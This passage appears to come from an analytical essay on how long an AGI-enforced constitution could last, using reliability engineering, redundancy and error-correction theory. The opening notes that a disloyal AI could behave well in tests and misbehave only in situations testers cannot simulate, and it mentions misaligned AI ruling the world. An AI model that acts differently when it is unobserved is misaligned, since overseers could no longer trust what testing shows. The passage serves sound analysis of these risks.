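The design could have flaws in the wording of the constitution, in the AGI's understanding of it or in the checks on the working systems. The founders could do a kind of burn-in by putting copies of the AGI through simulated crises, or by first using the method for a treaty with a narrow purpose. But testers can't simulate every situation that the real system will meet, and a disloyal system might recognise the ones they can't simulate and misbehave only there. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose close supervision in these unprecedented situations, along with tools for reading a system's internal computations. If the original AGI had a hidden fault, each copy would share it, and reloading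 the original would bring the fault back.

A factory can replace a chip that fails in its first week, but there might not be a second attempt after an AGI fails. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people can't solve alignment, or don't solve it in time, misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world and ordinary politics won't return. The founders' arrangement would then have failed early, and a different one might last a long time in its place.

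If an AGI faithfully enforced a constitution, some bad designs would persist instead of failing. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. Human institutions get rid of such clauses by amending, ignoring or replacing them, but an AGI would keep applying them unless the constitution provided a way to change it. A low rate of early failure would therefore not prove that the design was good.

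A contested founding is also dangerous because the institution still lacks two things that the argument for long life assumes, dominance and loyal AI systems that do its essential work. Human officers still command troops, human engineers still maintain the data centres, and rival powers can still interfere, so all the old causes of instability apply. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that getting the major powers to agree would be a much greater obstacle than the cost. They also warn that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that one year would bring the turmoil of many. A new arrangement might then face a very high hazard rate per calendar year just when it was weakest.

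Broad consent seems to help human constitutions last. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if the public ratifies them by referendum or through an elected convention, though only in democracies. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, but it had few defenders, and he annulled it after three years. A violent founding can also produce a durable regime. *Political science meets physical science* cites work by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who found that autocracies born in revolution tend to last very long because their founders eliminated every rival elite and the struggle united the victors. An AI-enforced arrangement could be founded in either way. However, the evidence on revolutionary regimes comes from revolutions that succeeded, so anyone planning such a founding would also have to consider the chance of losing.

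The founders would not need to achieve extreme stability on the first day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could begin with an expected life of a few decades, use that time to improve its systems, extend the expectation to a few hundred years, and continue from there. Suppose the hazard rate starts at h₀ and halves every τ years. The cumulative hazard of the whole early phase is then

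H = h₀ · τ / ln 2.

With a starting rate of 1% per year that halves every ten years, H is 0.14 and the arrangement has an 87% chance of surviving. The chance drops to 49% if the starting rate is 5%, or if the rate starts at 1% but takes fifty years to halve, so improving quickly matters as much as starting from a sound design. The arrangement can improve only while somebody can still change it, and until the founders give up that power, a faction that displaced them could use it too.

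## What repair does to the ageing of a system

A light bulb fails once, and its hazard rate describes the risk of that single event. A data centre loses disks, fans and processors all the time and keeps running, because technicians replace them. An AI-enforced arrangement would be more like the data centre. Its founders would need to know how often something in it breaks and how likely a break is to end it for good, two numbers that repair affects differently.

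### Hazard rate and failure frequency

*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) uses the usual definition of a repairable system as one that can be made to work fully again after a failure without replacing the whole system. The definition comes from a 1984 book by Ascher and Feingold, who complained that engineers kept analysing such systems as if they were parts that fail only once. A repairable system can fail repeatedly, and its failure frequency is the expected number of failures per unit of time at a given age.

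Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 hours before its first failure, then for 800, 600, 400 and 200 hours between later ones. A second pump has the same five intervals in reverse order. The first pump is deteriorating fast and the second is improving, but both have a mean time between failures of 600 hours. An analyst who treated the intervals as five separate lifetimes would see no difference between the pumps. Hogge (2012), in *Effective Measurement of Reliability of Repairable USAF Systems*, criticises the US Air Force for relying on this mean and cites a 1993 demonstration by John Usher in which the method for non-repairable parts gave the opposite of the correct answer.

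The rise at the end of the bathtub curve therefore means different things for parts and for repaired systems. A part fails only once, and the rise means that one still working is increasingly likely to fail. In a repaired system, it means that breakdowns become more frequent. At first this only adds expense, but the system's life ends when the owner can't keep up with the repairs or no longer wants to pay for them.

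The two numbers are connected by the chance that a repair is impossible. If a system has f failures a year, and each one independently has a probability u of being beyond repair, then its hazard rate is

h = f · u.

If a system fails 100 times a year and one failure in a million is beyond repair, its hazard rate is one in ten thousand per year. A 99% chance of lasting a million years requires a rate of one in a hundred million per year, which means only one failure in ten billion could be beyond repair.

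### Virtual age

Engineers call a repair perfect if it leaves the system "as good as new" and minimal if it leaves the system "as bad as old". Let h(t) be the hazard rate of a new system at age t, until its first failure. A perfect repair resets the system's age to zero, so the failure frequency becomes h(time since the last repair). After a minimal repair, the failure frequency is still h(t), where t is the system's full age. Changing a blown fuse in an old car is close to a minimal repair, because the car runs again but its other parts are as worn as before.

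In practice, most repairs fall somewhere between these extremes, as *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) points out. Kijima described the intermediate cases with a virtual age, which is the age at which a system that had never failed would be in the same condition. A twenty-year-old machine with a virtual age of three has the hazard rate of a three-year-old one. Virtual age rises with the clock between repairs, and each repair can lower it. Kijima proposed two rules for how far. If v is the virtual age just after the previous repair, X the time since then, and D a number from 0 to 1 for the share of wear that the repair leaves behind, the new virtual age is

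v + D · X in Model I, and D · (v + X) in Model II.

In Model I, a repair can undo only the wear since the previous repair, while in Model II it can also undo older wear. If mechanics service a machine once a year and remove 90% of the wear they can reach (D = 0.1), its virtual age in Model I is 100 years after 1,000 years and keeps growing. In Model II it never exceeds about 1.1 years. Under Model I, each service would have to remove 99.999% of the year's wear to keep the virtual age below ten years for a million years.

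Restoring an AI system from an exact stored copy removes all damage to it, however old, which corresponds to Model II with D equal to zero. This is the strongest technical reason to expect that such a system could avoid wear-out, but it applies only to what the copy contains. The buildings, power lines and laws around the system need their own repairs, which may leave some damage unrepaired each time.

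Occasional perfect repairs can be enough to keep a system from ageing indefinitely. In a model by Brown and Proschan, each repair is perfect with probability p and minimal otherwise. If p is 0.1, one repair in ten, on average, makes the system as good as new, and the rest leave it as worn as it was just before the failure.

Lindqvist notes that virtual age matters only if the hazard rate changes with age. Repairing a system after a random failure gets it running again but does not make the next random failure less likely.

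### Drenick's theorem

Replacing one part doesn't make a whole system new. Ascher (1970) worked this out for a system of two parts in *Hazard Functions, Renewal Rates and Peril Rates*. If nobody knows which part caused the first failure, the times to the first and second failures are independent and follow the same distribution only if both parts have constant hazard rates. Otherwise the system's past affects its later failures, because the repair leaves it with one new part and one old part.

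With thousands of parts, this memory fades. R. F. Drenick proved in 1960 that a system made of many parts, each of which wears out, can still fail at a constant rate. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, review the conditions for his result:

- The failure of any one part stops the system.
- The parts fail independently, and each accounts for a negligible share of all failures.
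- Somebody replaces a failed part immediately.
- The system has run long enough to settle into equilibrium.

As the number of parts grows, the times between system failures then approach those of a purely random process, with a failure frequency of

Λ = 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 1/μ₃ + …,

where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the mean lives of the parts. (A further technical condition limits how sharply a new part's risk can behave near age zero, and all the common lifetime distributions meet it.)

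The reason is that the parts' ages spread out. At any moment some parts are new, some are partly worn and some are nearly worn out, and this mix hardly changes from year to year. Replacing one failed part among thousands barely changes the risk of another failure the next day. Telephone engineers had noticed something similar decades earlier. Each subscriber calls rarely and in their own pattern, but the combined calls arriving at a busy exchange look random. Palm published the first proof of this in 1943.

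The number of parts a system needs before its failures look roughly random depends on how the parts' lifetimes are distributed. In simulations by Collins and Huzurbazar, ten parts were enough when all the lifetimes came from one family of probability distributions, while a mixture of three families needed more. They also simulated 1,000 pipe sections of the kind found in nuclear power plants. Each section deteriorated in stages, but the failures of the whole pipeline looked roughly random.

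Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, all new on the first day, whose lives average ten years with a standard deviation of two years. If technicians replace each part as soon as it fails, the system's failure frequency eventually settles.

| Age of the system (years) | Part failures per year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 200 |
| 15 | 38 |
| 20 | 143 |
| 25 | 70 |
| 30 | 120 |
| 50 | 104 |

The first generation of parts fails in a wave around year 10, and the second in a broader wave around year 20. PTC's *Constant Failure Rate*, a page from a software manual, describes the same damped swings. After year 50 the failure frequency stays within about 4% of 100 a year, which is the number of parts divided by their mean life. An observer who stopped watching at year 10 would conclude that the system was wearing out rapidly. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* notes that owners retire many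 real machines before they reach the steady state.

Replacement has stopped this system from wearing out, although each of its parts still does. The system still has 100 part failures a year. That number depends only on the mean life of the parts, so it would be the same if they failed purely at random after ten years on average. If any single part failure were fatal to an arrangement with 1,000 parts, a hazard rate of one in a hundred million per year would require parts that last 100 billion years on average. No hardware will last that long, so the arrangement would have to withstand the loss of parts without harm while it waits for replacements.

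Drenick's theorem also doesn't cover parts that are never replaced. Lindqvist gives the example of a tractor whose owner fits a new engine after each major failure but doesn't maintain the rest. If the rest of the tractor wears, its engines will need replacing more and more often, even though each was new when fitted. New copies of an AI system could fail in the same way if they depended on sensors or records that were slowly decaying. A defect shared by all the parts would violate the theorem's assumption that parts fail independently, and failures would then come in bursts.

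### The costs and risks of overhaul

Owners can also replace or overhaul parts before they fail. Nowlan and Heap calculated how this would affect the Boeing 737 engine, whose hazard rate rises with age. The table gives the results per million flight hours. The rows for 1,000 and 3,000 hours were worked out from their survival figures.

| Overhaul at | Failures | Scheduled removals | Total visits to the workshop |
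|---|---|---|---|
| no fixed age | 552 | 0 | 552 |
| 3,000 hours | 487 | 106 | 593 |
| 2,000 hours | 416 | 302 | 718 |
| 1,000 hours | 367 | 826 | 1,193 |

A limit of 2,000 hours cuts the failure frequency from 0.552 to 0.416 per 1,000 hours. Per million hours, that prevents 136 failures but adds 166 workshop visits, because many of the engines removed at 2,000 hours would have run for much longer. On workshop costs alone, the limit saves money only if a scheduled overhaul costs less than 45% of a repair after a failure. Lowering the limit to 1,000 hours prevents another 49 failures but adds another 475 visits, nearly ten for each failure prevented, and still leaves two-thirds of the original failures.

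Nowlan and Heap preferred to inspect parts and repair only those that showed signs of trouble. In one engine, 24 bolts held an air seal between two turbine stages. Mechanics turned the fan slowly by hand and listened for broken bolts rattling inside. The engine could stay in service with three or fewer broken bolts, but it needed an internal inspection within 75 hours if four or more had broken. This approach requires a detectable warning sign and a fairly consistent interval between the sign and the failure. Founders who wanted to inspect the AI systems enforcing a constitution would need to identify a comparable warning sign.

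Overhaul can also bring back infant mortality, because it introduces new material and fresh assembly. *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) therefore defines a perfect repair as one that sets the system's virtual age to the end of the early phase. In this model, a repair during the early phase improves the system by raising its virtual age.

Rebuilding a system from scratch can greatly increase its risk of failure if its hazard rate falls with age. One of the imaginary arrangements in the earlier table of Weibull curves had such a hazard rate, with a shape parameter of 0.5 and a scale of one million years. It has a 1% chance of failing in its first century. If it survives 100,000 years, its chance of failing in the next century is 0.016%. Rebuilding it at that point would raise the risk for the next century about sixtyfold.

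An exact copy of a program that has run for years largely avoids this problem, because it has only the defects of the original, whereas a replacement engine may have defects that the old one didn't. A new version of the program, however, can add defects. James Albright, a retired US Air Force pilot, argues in Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* that modern aircraft follow a "worn sawtooth" instead of a bathtub, because each batch of software fixes starts a new cycle of problems, which people hope will be smaller than the last. He mentions a Qantas Airbus that pitched violently nose-down several times in 2008, when a design flaw let a false reading from one sensor trigger the command. Albright is drawing on experience and has no failure statistics for the curve, but the pattern is what one would expect if every update brought back a little infant mortality. AI systems that were updated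 regularly would face the same risk with each new version.

### Failures that nobody notices

Some parts do nothing until an emergency. If an aircraft's fire alarm breaks, the crew won't notice until someone tests it or there is a fire. Nowlan and Heap call this a hidden failure. It has no immediate consequences, but it leaves the aircraft exposed to a second failure that the broken part should have caught.

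Nowlan and Heap give the example of a device that fails once in 2,000 hours on average and that mechanics check every 500 hours. The device certainly works just after a check, and just before the next it has a exp(−0.25), or 78%, chance of still working. They average the two to get an availability of 89%, which means that the device would fail to respond in about one emergency out of nine. Checking every 100 hours would raise its availability to about 98%. Airlines test the fire-warning system of an aircraft's engines before every flight.

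An AI-enforced arrangement would have many such devices, including backup copies, emergency shutdown systems and reserve power plants. If an emergency occurred once every ten years and the only safeguard were available 89% of the time, the safeguard would be broken during an emergency about once in 90 years. Reducing that to once in a hundred million years would require the safeguard to be unavailable no more than one ten-millionth of the time. If it still failed as often, somebody would have to check it every 1.4 seconds and repair it instantly. A computer can check a small stored file that often, but a safeguard against a military coup is much harder to test because a realistic rehearsal takes time and could be dangerous.

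### Animals that hardly age

Living bodies are also repairable systems, and a few seem to avoid wear-out. The best-studied is *Hydra*, a tiny freshwater polyp. Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues followed 2,256 polyps of two species for a total of 3.9 million days, in cohorts aged from zero to more than 41 years (*Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra*, 2015). The polyps' death rate was very low and did not rise with age, and their fertility did not systematically decline.

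According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Forever Young* (2015), a *Hydra* polyp has a 0.6% chance of dying in any year. At that rate, 5% of a group would still be alive after 500 years. In two of the twelve cohorts, the risk was so low that 5% would still be alive after 3,000 years. These projections are based on about ten years of observation, so they assume that the risk stays the same at ages nobody has observed. *Hydra* replaces all its cells within four weeks, which removes damaged ones. As in Drenick's system, the parts keep dying but the whole doesn't age.

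But *Hydra*'s risk of death is constant but not zero. At 0.6% per year, only about six polyps in a million would remain after 2,000 years, and the rate is 600,000 times the target of one in a hundred million per year. Most of the deaths in the laboratory were accidents, such as polyps sticking to the lid of their dish and drying out, or falling on the floor. The researchers excluded these accidents from the 0.6%, so the full death rate was higher, even in a basement without predators.

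*Hydra*'s lack of ageing also depends on its surroundings and on continued maintenance. *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis* reports that polyps of one species began to age when kept at 10 °C. *Conditional Senescence and Longevity Mechanisms in Early-Branching Metazoans* reports that in another species, drugs that block autophagy cause a decline that looks like ageing. Autophagy is the process by which cells break down and recycle their damaged components. Evidently these animals can wear out when their repair processes fail.

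In *Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates*, Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2024) analysed 6,893 naked mole-rats (mouse-sized African rodents), 755 of which had died, and found no rise in the hazard rate with age. By their estimate, more than half of the animals that reach adulthood would survive to age 35, which implies a hazard rate of a little under 2% per year. Critics had objected that missing early records could have distorted the team's earlier study, but data collected after that study showed the same flat rate. Other laboratories can't easily check the result because no other collection of this size exists. Damaraland mole-rats, a related species that the team kept in similar conditions, did show a rising hazard rate, so good care alone doesn't explain the naked mole-rats' flat rate.

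Claims that some wild animals don't age deserve more suspicion. *An explanation for negligible senescence in animals* (Xia and Møller, 2022) simulated populations in which researchers know only when they last saw each animal, as is usual for birds. Populations that aged could appear to have a constant or even falling death rate. For herring gulls, a constant death rate implied that the oldest of 1,000 birds would reach 170 years, but the oldest on record was 34. This objection doesn't apply to *Hydra*, since each polyp lived in its own dish.

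### What repair depends on

The laboratory polyps repaired themselves, but they relied on people for food. For almost ten years, scientists and assistants placed tiny shellfish into their tentacles three times a week and kept the water at 18 °C. Every maintained system similarly depends on things outside the part being repaired.

Repairing large systems takes many spare parts and workers. Hogge reports that in 2009 the US Department of Defense managed more than 4 million items of spare parts and other supplies, worth over $91 billion, and that the Air Force's repair network employed nearly 50,000 maintainers. Records from Meta and Lablup show about 0.2 failures per GPU per year. At that rate, a system running on 100,000 GPUs would need about 20,000 interventions a year. Many would be restarts or minor fixes, but some would require new chips, and therefore working chip factories and their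 suppliers.

Repairers also need to know what has gone wrong and have a reference for what the repaired system should be like. Microsoft's engineers had to deal with accelerators whose faults did not yet have error codes. The reference for an engine is a set of drawings and tolerances, and in MacAskill's design it is the stored original AGI. Without a trustworthy reference, a repairer can't tell damage from an intended change. Even with a perfect reference, maintenance can restore the reliability inherent in a design but can't raise it, as Nowlan and Heap stress.

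Finally, someone has to do the repairs and be willing to keep paying for them. When Albright worked on aircraft budgets at the Pentagon, the C-141 transport plane was in its third year of maintenance cuts, and the share of planes fit to fly fell each year. The main cause was a cockpit instrument that tended to fail every 20 hours. The engineers knew how to fix the problem, and a replacement would have paid for itself in two years, but the Air Force rejected it because it planned to retire the plane. The C-141 kept flying with the faulty instrument for years.

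In an AI-enforced arrangement, AI systems might do most of the repairs, including repairs to one another and to the machines that make spares. Maintenance would then no longer depend on human budgets and patience, but the repairers would be part of the system they maintain. If they stopped working, the steady state would end quickly. In the example with 1,000 parts, half the parts would fail within five years of the last replacement, and 92% within ten.

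## How redundancy and error correction make loss rare

A system that keeps losing parts can survive if no single loss is fatal. For stored information, such as the original AGI in MacAskill's design, the simplest method is to keep several copies in different places and replace each lost copy from an intact one. The information is then lost only if all the copies are missing or damaged at the same time.

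### Copies and repairs

Suppose there are n copies that fail independently, each at a rate of a per year. A lost copy takes 1/r years to replace on average, so r is the repair rate. If r is much larger than a, each copy is missing about a/r of the time.

Total loss happens when only one copy is left and that one fails too. Any of the n copies could be the last, so the system is down to a single copy for a fraction n(a/r)ⁿ⁻¹ of the time. During those periods the last copy fails at rate a. Multiplying the two gives the hazard rate for total loss, n · aⁿ / rⁿ⁻¹. The mean time until all the copies are gone is one divided by this rate:

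T ≈ rⁿ⁻¹ / (n · aⁿ).

The table applies the formula to copies that each fail once in ten years on average (a = 0.1).

| Average time to replace a lost copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a day (r = 365) | 18,000 years | 44 million years | 120 billion years |
| a week (r = 52) | 2,600 years | 0.9 million years | 350 million years |
| a month (r = 12) | 600 years | 48,000 years | 4.3 million years |

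If each failed copy is replaced in a week, every extra copy multiplies the system's expected life by a few hundred. Four copies have a hazard rate of about one in 350 million per year, even though each copy is as fragile as an ordinary hard drive. This is below the one in 100 million per year needed for a 99% chance of lasting a million years. The hazard rate also stays constant, because a full set of fresh copies is in the same condition whether the system is one year old or a million.

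Nearly all of this benefit comes from repair. If nobody replaces failed copies, the last of four fails after 21 years on average, only about twice as long as a single copy lasts. The speed of repair matters as much as the number of copies, since the formula raises r to the power n − 1. Three copies last ten times as long when failed ones are replaced in a day as four copies do when replacement takes a month.

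Buying better copies is often a poor substitute for adding more. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, compared a consumer hard drive with one that cost fourteen times as much. Over five years, the expensive drive would reduce the expected number of bit errors only from 8 to 6. If failures of whole copies fell in the same proportion, a system of four copies on expensive drives would last about three times as long as one with four copies on consumer drives. Adding a fifth consumer drive instead would make the system last about 400 times as long.

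A repair can't begin until somebody notices the damage. Baker and colleagues emphasise latent faults, the storage counterpart of Nowlan and Heap's hidden failures, and cite an estimate that silent faults in blocks of data occur five times as often as whole-disk failures. If operators check the four copies only once a year, the data is lost when all four fail between two checks. The probability of that is about 0.095⁴, or one in 12,000, so the expected life drops from 350 million years to 12,000, however quickly the operators repair the faults they find. Storage engineers therefore "scrub" their disks: they regularly read everything and repair whatever has changed.

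### Error-correcting codes

A computer can correct small errors, such as a single bit that flips from 0 to 1, by storing three copies of every bit and taking the majority value, but this triples the storage it needs. Error-correcting codes give similar protection with less storage by adding extra bits that each depend on several data bits.

A code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four data bits with three check bits. The bits occupy positions 1 to 7, with the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers positions 4 to 7. The computer sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones. If the bit at position 5 later flips, checks 1 and 4 fail because their groups now contain an odd number of ones, while check 2 still passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 1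 + 4, gives the position of the wrong bit, and the computer flips it back.

If each stored bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, four unprotected bits contain an error 3.9% of the time. Storing each bit three times reduces this to 0.12%. Hamming's code reduces it only to 0.2%, but needs little more than half as much storage as triplication.

One might expect that driving the error rate towards zero would take ever more check bits for each data bit. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that it doesn't. His noisy-channel theorem applies to storage as well as to communication. If each bit flips independently with probability p, one stored bit can carry up to

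C = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of data, and below this limit the chance of any error can be as small as one likes, provided that the code works on long enough blocks. For p = 1%, C is 0.92, so about 9% of extra storage is enough.

Long blocks help because the fraction of wrong bits is more predictable. In a block of 100 bits with a 1% error rate, more than 1.1% of the bits are wrong about a quarter of the time. In a block of a million bits, that practically never happens, so a code that can handle slightly more than the average number of errors almost always succeeds. Shannon's theorem doesn't show how to build such codes, but according to Forethought, the best modern ones come close to his limit.

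The theorem covers a single pass through a noisy channel. Stored data are continuously exposed to noise, so errors accumulate until they exceed what the code can correct. Storage systems therefore need scrubbing as well as a code, so that each correction resets the error count to zero.

### Computing with unreliable parts

An AI system also has to run, and computation is harder to protect than storage. Each step of a computation uses the results of earlier steps, so one early error can corrupt all the later results. The circuits that compare copies and correct errors can also fail.

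The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to get around this. His basic component is a majority gate, which has three inputs and outputs whichever value at least two of them share. The gate itself errs with probability ε. Three machines carry out the same calculation and send their answers to the gate. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the gate's output is wrong with probability

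η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression in the second bracket is the chance that at least two machines are wrong. Voting makes this chance smaller than η, but the gate adds errors of its own. The outcome after many repetitions depends on which effect is stronger.

With gates that err 1% of the time and machines that start with a 10% error rate, the error rate falls to 3.7% after one round and 1.4% after two. It then settles just above 1%, the floor set by the gates' own errors, and stays there however many rounds follow. With gates that err 20% of the time, even machines that start with a 1% error rate get worse, rising to 20%, 26% and 30% over the first three rounds and eventually to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The threshold between the two outcomes is a gate error rate of one in six. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) reviews later work that built on von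 Neumann's idea to find exact thresholds for majority gates with different numbers of inputs.

In a real circuit, the three wires that enter a gate usually carry different messages, so simple voting isn't always possible. Von Neumann's first general construction dealt with this by roughly tripling the number of gates for every additional step in the computation. It required gates that err less than 0.73% of the time. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

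His second construction, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires carrying the same message. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and sets each output wire to the majority value of three input wires. If 90% of the wires were on before this stage, about 97% are on after it, which corrects small errors before they can add up. The shuffling is essential because wires that descend from the same faulty gate would otherwise be grouped together, and the majority value would repeat their error.

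Von Neumann calculated the results of multiplexing for NAND gates, from which engineers can build any logic circuit. It works if the gates err less than about 1.07% of the time. The table gives his figures for gates that err 0.5% of the time.

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that one operation goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
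| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

(The editor of the lectures recalculated these figures and got values up to five times higher. The difference corresponds to fewer than a thousand extra wires per bundle.)

The chance of a malfunction falls so steeply because a bundle fails only when many of its wires are wrong at once, which becomes exponentially less likely as the bundle grows. If that chance is e⁻ᶜᴺ, where N is the number of wires in a bundle and c depends on the quality of the gates, a computation with w operations has a total chance of failure of about w · e⁻ᶜᴺ. To keep the total constant while w grows, N has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of w. In von Neumann's example, making a computation ten times as long requires about 1,150 more wires in each bundle, whether it started with a billion operations or a billion billion. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas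 in the presence of noise* (2023), Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved rigorously that this logarithmic overhead is enough.

This allows very long operation with surprisingly little extra hardware. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make errors 1,600 times rarer, extending the eight hours to about a year and a half. By the same table, bundles of about 24,000 wires would give a million years between errors with only about 70% more hardware than the eight-hour design.

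The first step, from no protection to eight hours, requires 14,000-fold redundancy, which von Neumann considered impractical with the technology of his day. But he assumed gates that failed once in 200 operations. Modern chips are so reliable that, as Forethought notes, engineers rarely use error-corrected computation except in some especially important applications.

Voting can't protect the last component. If all the computers in a missile base agree but a single switch fires the missile, the system is no more reliable than the switch. Von Neumann's bundles avoid this problem within the computer because they carry the answer out on many wires, but eventually a machine has to act on it. An arrangement that used physical force would need redundancy in its weapons and vehicles too, for example by requiring several independent controllers to agree before anything moves.

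### Self-repair without an outside repairer

AI systems might not be able to keep repairing one another indefinitely, because faults could also destroy the repair mechanism. Mathematicians have studied this problem using cellular automata, which are arrays of identical cells that repeatedly update their states by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. In a noisy automaton, every cell occasionally ends up in a wrong state.

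Andrei Toom found a rule that corrects errors on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell adopts the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Suppose the whole grid should be 0 and noise has created a patch of ones. The cell at the patch's north-eastern corner has two neighbours with the correct value, so it returns to 0 and exposes the cells behind it. A patch of any size shrinks from that corner until it disappears. If the noise is weak enough, an infinite grid never loses the information about whether it started with zeros or ones.

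In a single row of cells this is much harder, because the states near the edge of a large patch don't show which side is wrong. Many researchers believed that no noisy row could store information forever (the positive rates conjecture). Gács (1986) disproved this for cells that all update at the same moment, and *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) did the same for cells that update at irregular times. In Gács's automaton, each group of cells simulates one larger, more reliable cell, and groups of these simulate still larger ones, without end. A simulated cell fails only if at least two separate faults hit its group at about the same time, so its failure probability is roughly the square of the probability one level below. If ordinary cells failed once in a thousand steps, the next levels would fail about once in a million and once in a trillion.

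The hierarchy exists only in the states of the cells, so the cells constantly rebuild it as noise damages it. If a group's structure is inconsistent, its cells erase themselves and healthy neighbours fill the gap. This proves that a uniform system can maintain itself without a protected centre or outside repairer.

The proof requires faults to be rare and transient. A transient fault changes a cell's state but never the rule it follows, so no cell is ever permanently broken. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) describes the automaton as stable against any amount of noise, but Gács's theorem bounds the error probability by a constant times the noise level, which guarantees something only if the noise is low. The paper also reports that very few people have managed to simulate the automaton, because it is exceptionally large and complicated. The proof shows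 that such reliability is possible, but the automaton is not a practical design for a data centre.

Only an infinite row of cells can store information forever. In a finite row, there is always some chance that enough faults coincide to erase everything, so given unlimited time this will happen. But Gács also proved that the storage time increases faster than any fixed power of the number of cells. A finite system can therefore have an extremely low, though nonzero, hazard rate.

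### A petabyte for a billion years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction would make errors extremely unlikely even over billions of years. In a comment on an online version of the paper, a reader named Trammell objected that, for any given amount of redundancy, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. He asked how much extra storage would keep the chance of an error in a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) below 1% for a billion years.

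In his reply, Finnveden assumed that each bit flips with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day. He took this figure for computer memory from an answer on a programming forum and considered it pessimistic for long-term storage. In his calculation, the computer stores each bit N times and resets all N copies to their majority value once a day.

| Times each bit is stored | Result after a billion years |
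|---|---|
| 1 | any given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | about two million wrong bits in the petabyte |
| 5 | a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is correct |

With five copies of a bit, at least three would have to flip on the same day to corrupt it. Local disasters such as earthquakes need separate protection, so Finnveden added backups at five sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data and that operators replace lost data within a day. Under these assumptions, there is a 99.96% probability that at least one site always has the data. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes.

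The formula for n copies gives the sites a slightly lower chance of survival, 99.8%. Finnveden counted only cases in which all five sites fail on the same calendar day, so he missed those that straddle midnight. The difference doesn't affect his conclusion.

Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden answered that it might if it protected everything this way, but not if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. Better codes would also remove most of the extra storage. A standard type of code adds 30 check bits to every 512 data bits, so each site would need 1.06 petabytes instead of five. The code can correct any three errors among those 542 bits. With Finnveden's error rate and daily scrubbing, the chance of losing any part of the petabyte in a billion years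 would be about one in a billion.

Trammell's general point still holds, because no fixed amount of redundancy can prevent loss forever. But the amount needed grows very slowly with the length of time the data must last. Storing each bit seven times instead of five would extend the billion years to more than 10¹⁹ at the same risk, far longer than anyone could expect the other assumptions to hold. Formation Research, a group that studies how features of society could become permanent, goes too far when it concludes that a digital entity can preserve its control "without error in perpetuity".

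Finnveden conceded that his calculation doesn't apply to a hard drive that sits untouched for a billion years. Error correction can't help if the whole drive loses its magnetism, and he was unsure how hard it would be to build a medium that doesn't age. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which CD-ROMs sold as reliable for decades often lasted only two to five years. Finnveden's scheme needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware, because the data can outlast the drives only if copying never stops for long.

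### The assumptions behind the numbers

These methods protect stored information and the correct execution of programs, but they don't ensure that the programs' decisions are wise. An error-correcting code would detect no error if an AI system reasoned its way to a new goal while its hardware worked perfectly.

The protection also requires discrete data. A memory cell that should hold 1 but has drifted to 0.9 can be reset to 1, which removes small errors before they accumulate. An analogue signal can take any value, so a drifted value can't be recognised and reset, which is why each copy of an analogue tape is a little worse than the last. Almost all AI systems already meet this requirement because they run on discrete numbers.

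The error rate must also stay below the threshold, and von Neumann admitted that his assumption of a constant error rate was unrealistic. Real components differ from one another and change over time. If the error rate of ageing chips rises above the threshold, adding more of them no longer helps, so somebody has to replace them before that happens.

Some kinds of damage are harder to detect promptly than flipped bits. A file with every bit intact is still useless if nobody has the decryption key or a program that can read it. A useful check therefore has to load and run the stored AI system, as well as compare its bits with those of the other copies.

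The corrector must be trustworthy, since it needs permission to overwrite every copy. A faulty or hijacked corrector could replace all the good copies with a bad one, and the faster it worked, the less time anyone would have to stop it.

The most important assumption is that failures are independent. Four copies with weekly repair have a hazard rate of one in 350 million per year only if nothing can destroy them together. If an event that destroys all four happens once in 10,000 years on average, the hazard rate is at least one in 10,000 per year, and adding a hundred copies exposed to the same event would not bring it below that.

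## Failures that hit every copy at once

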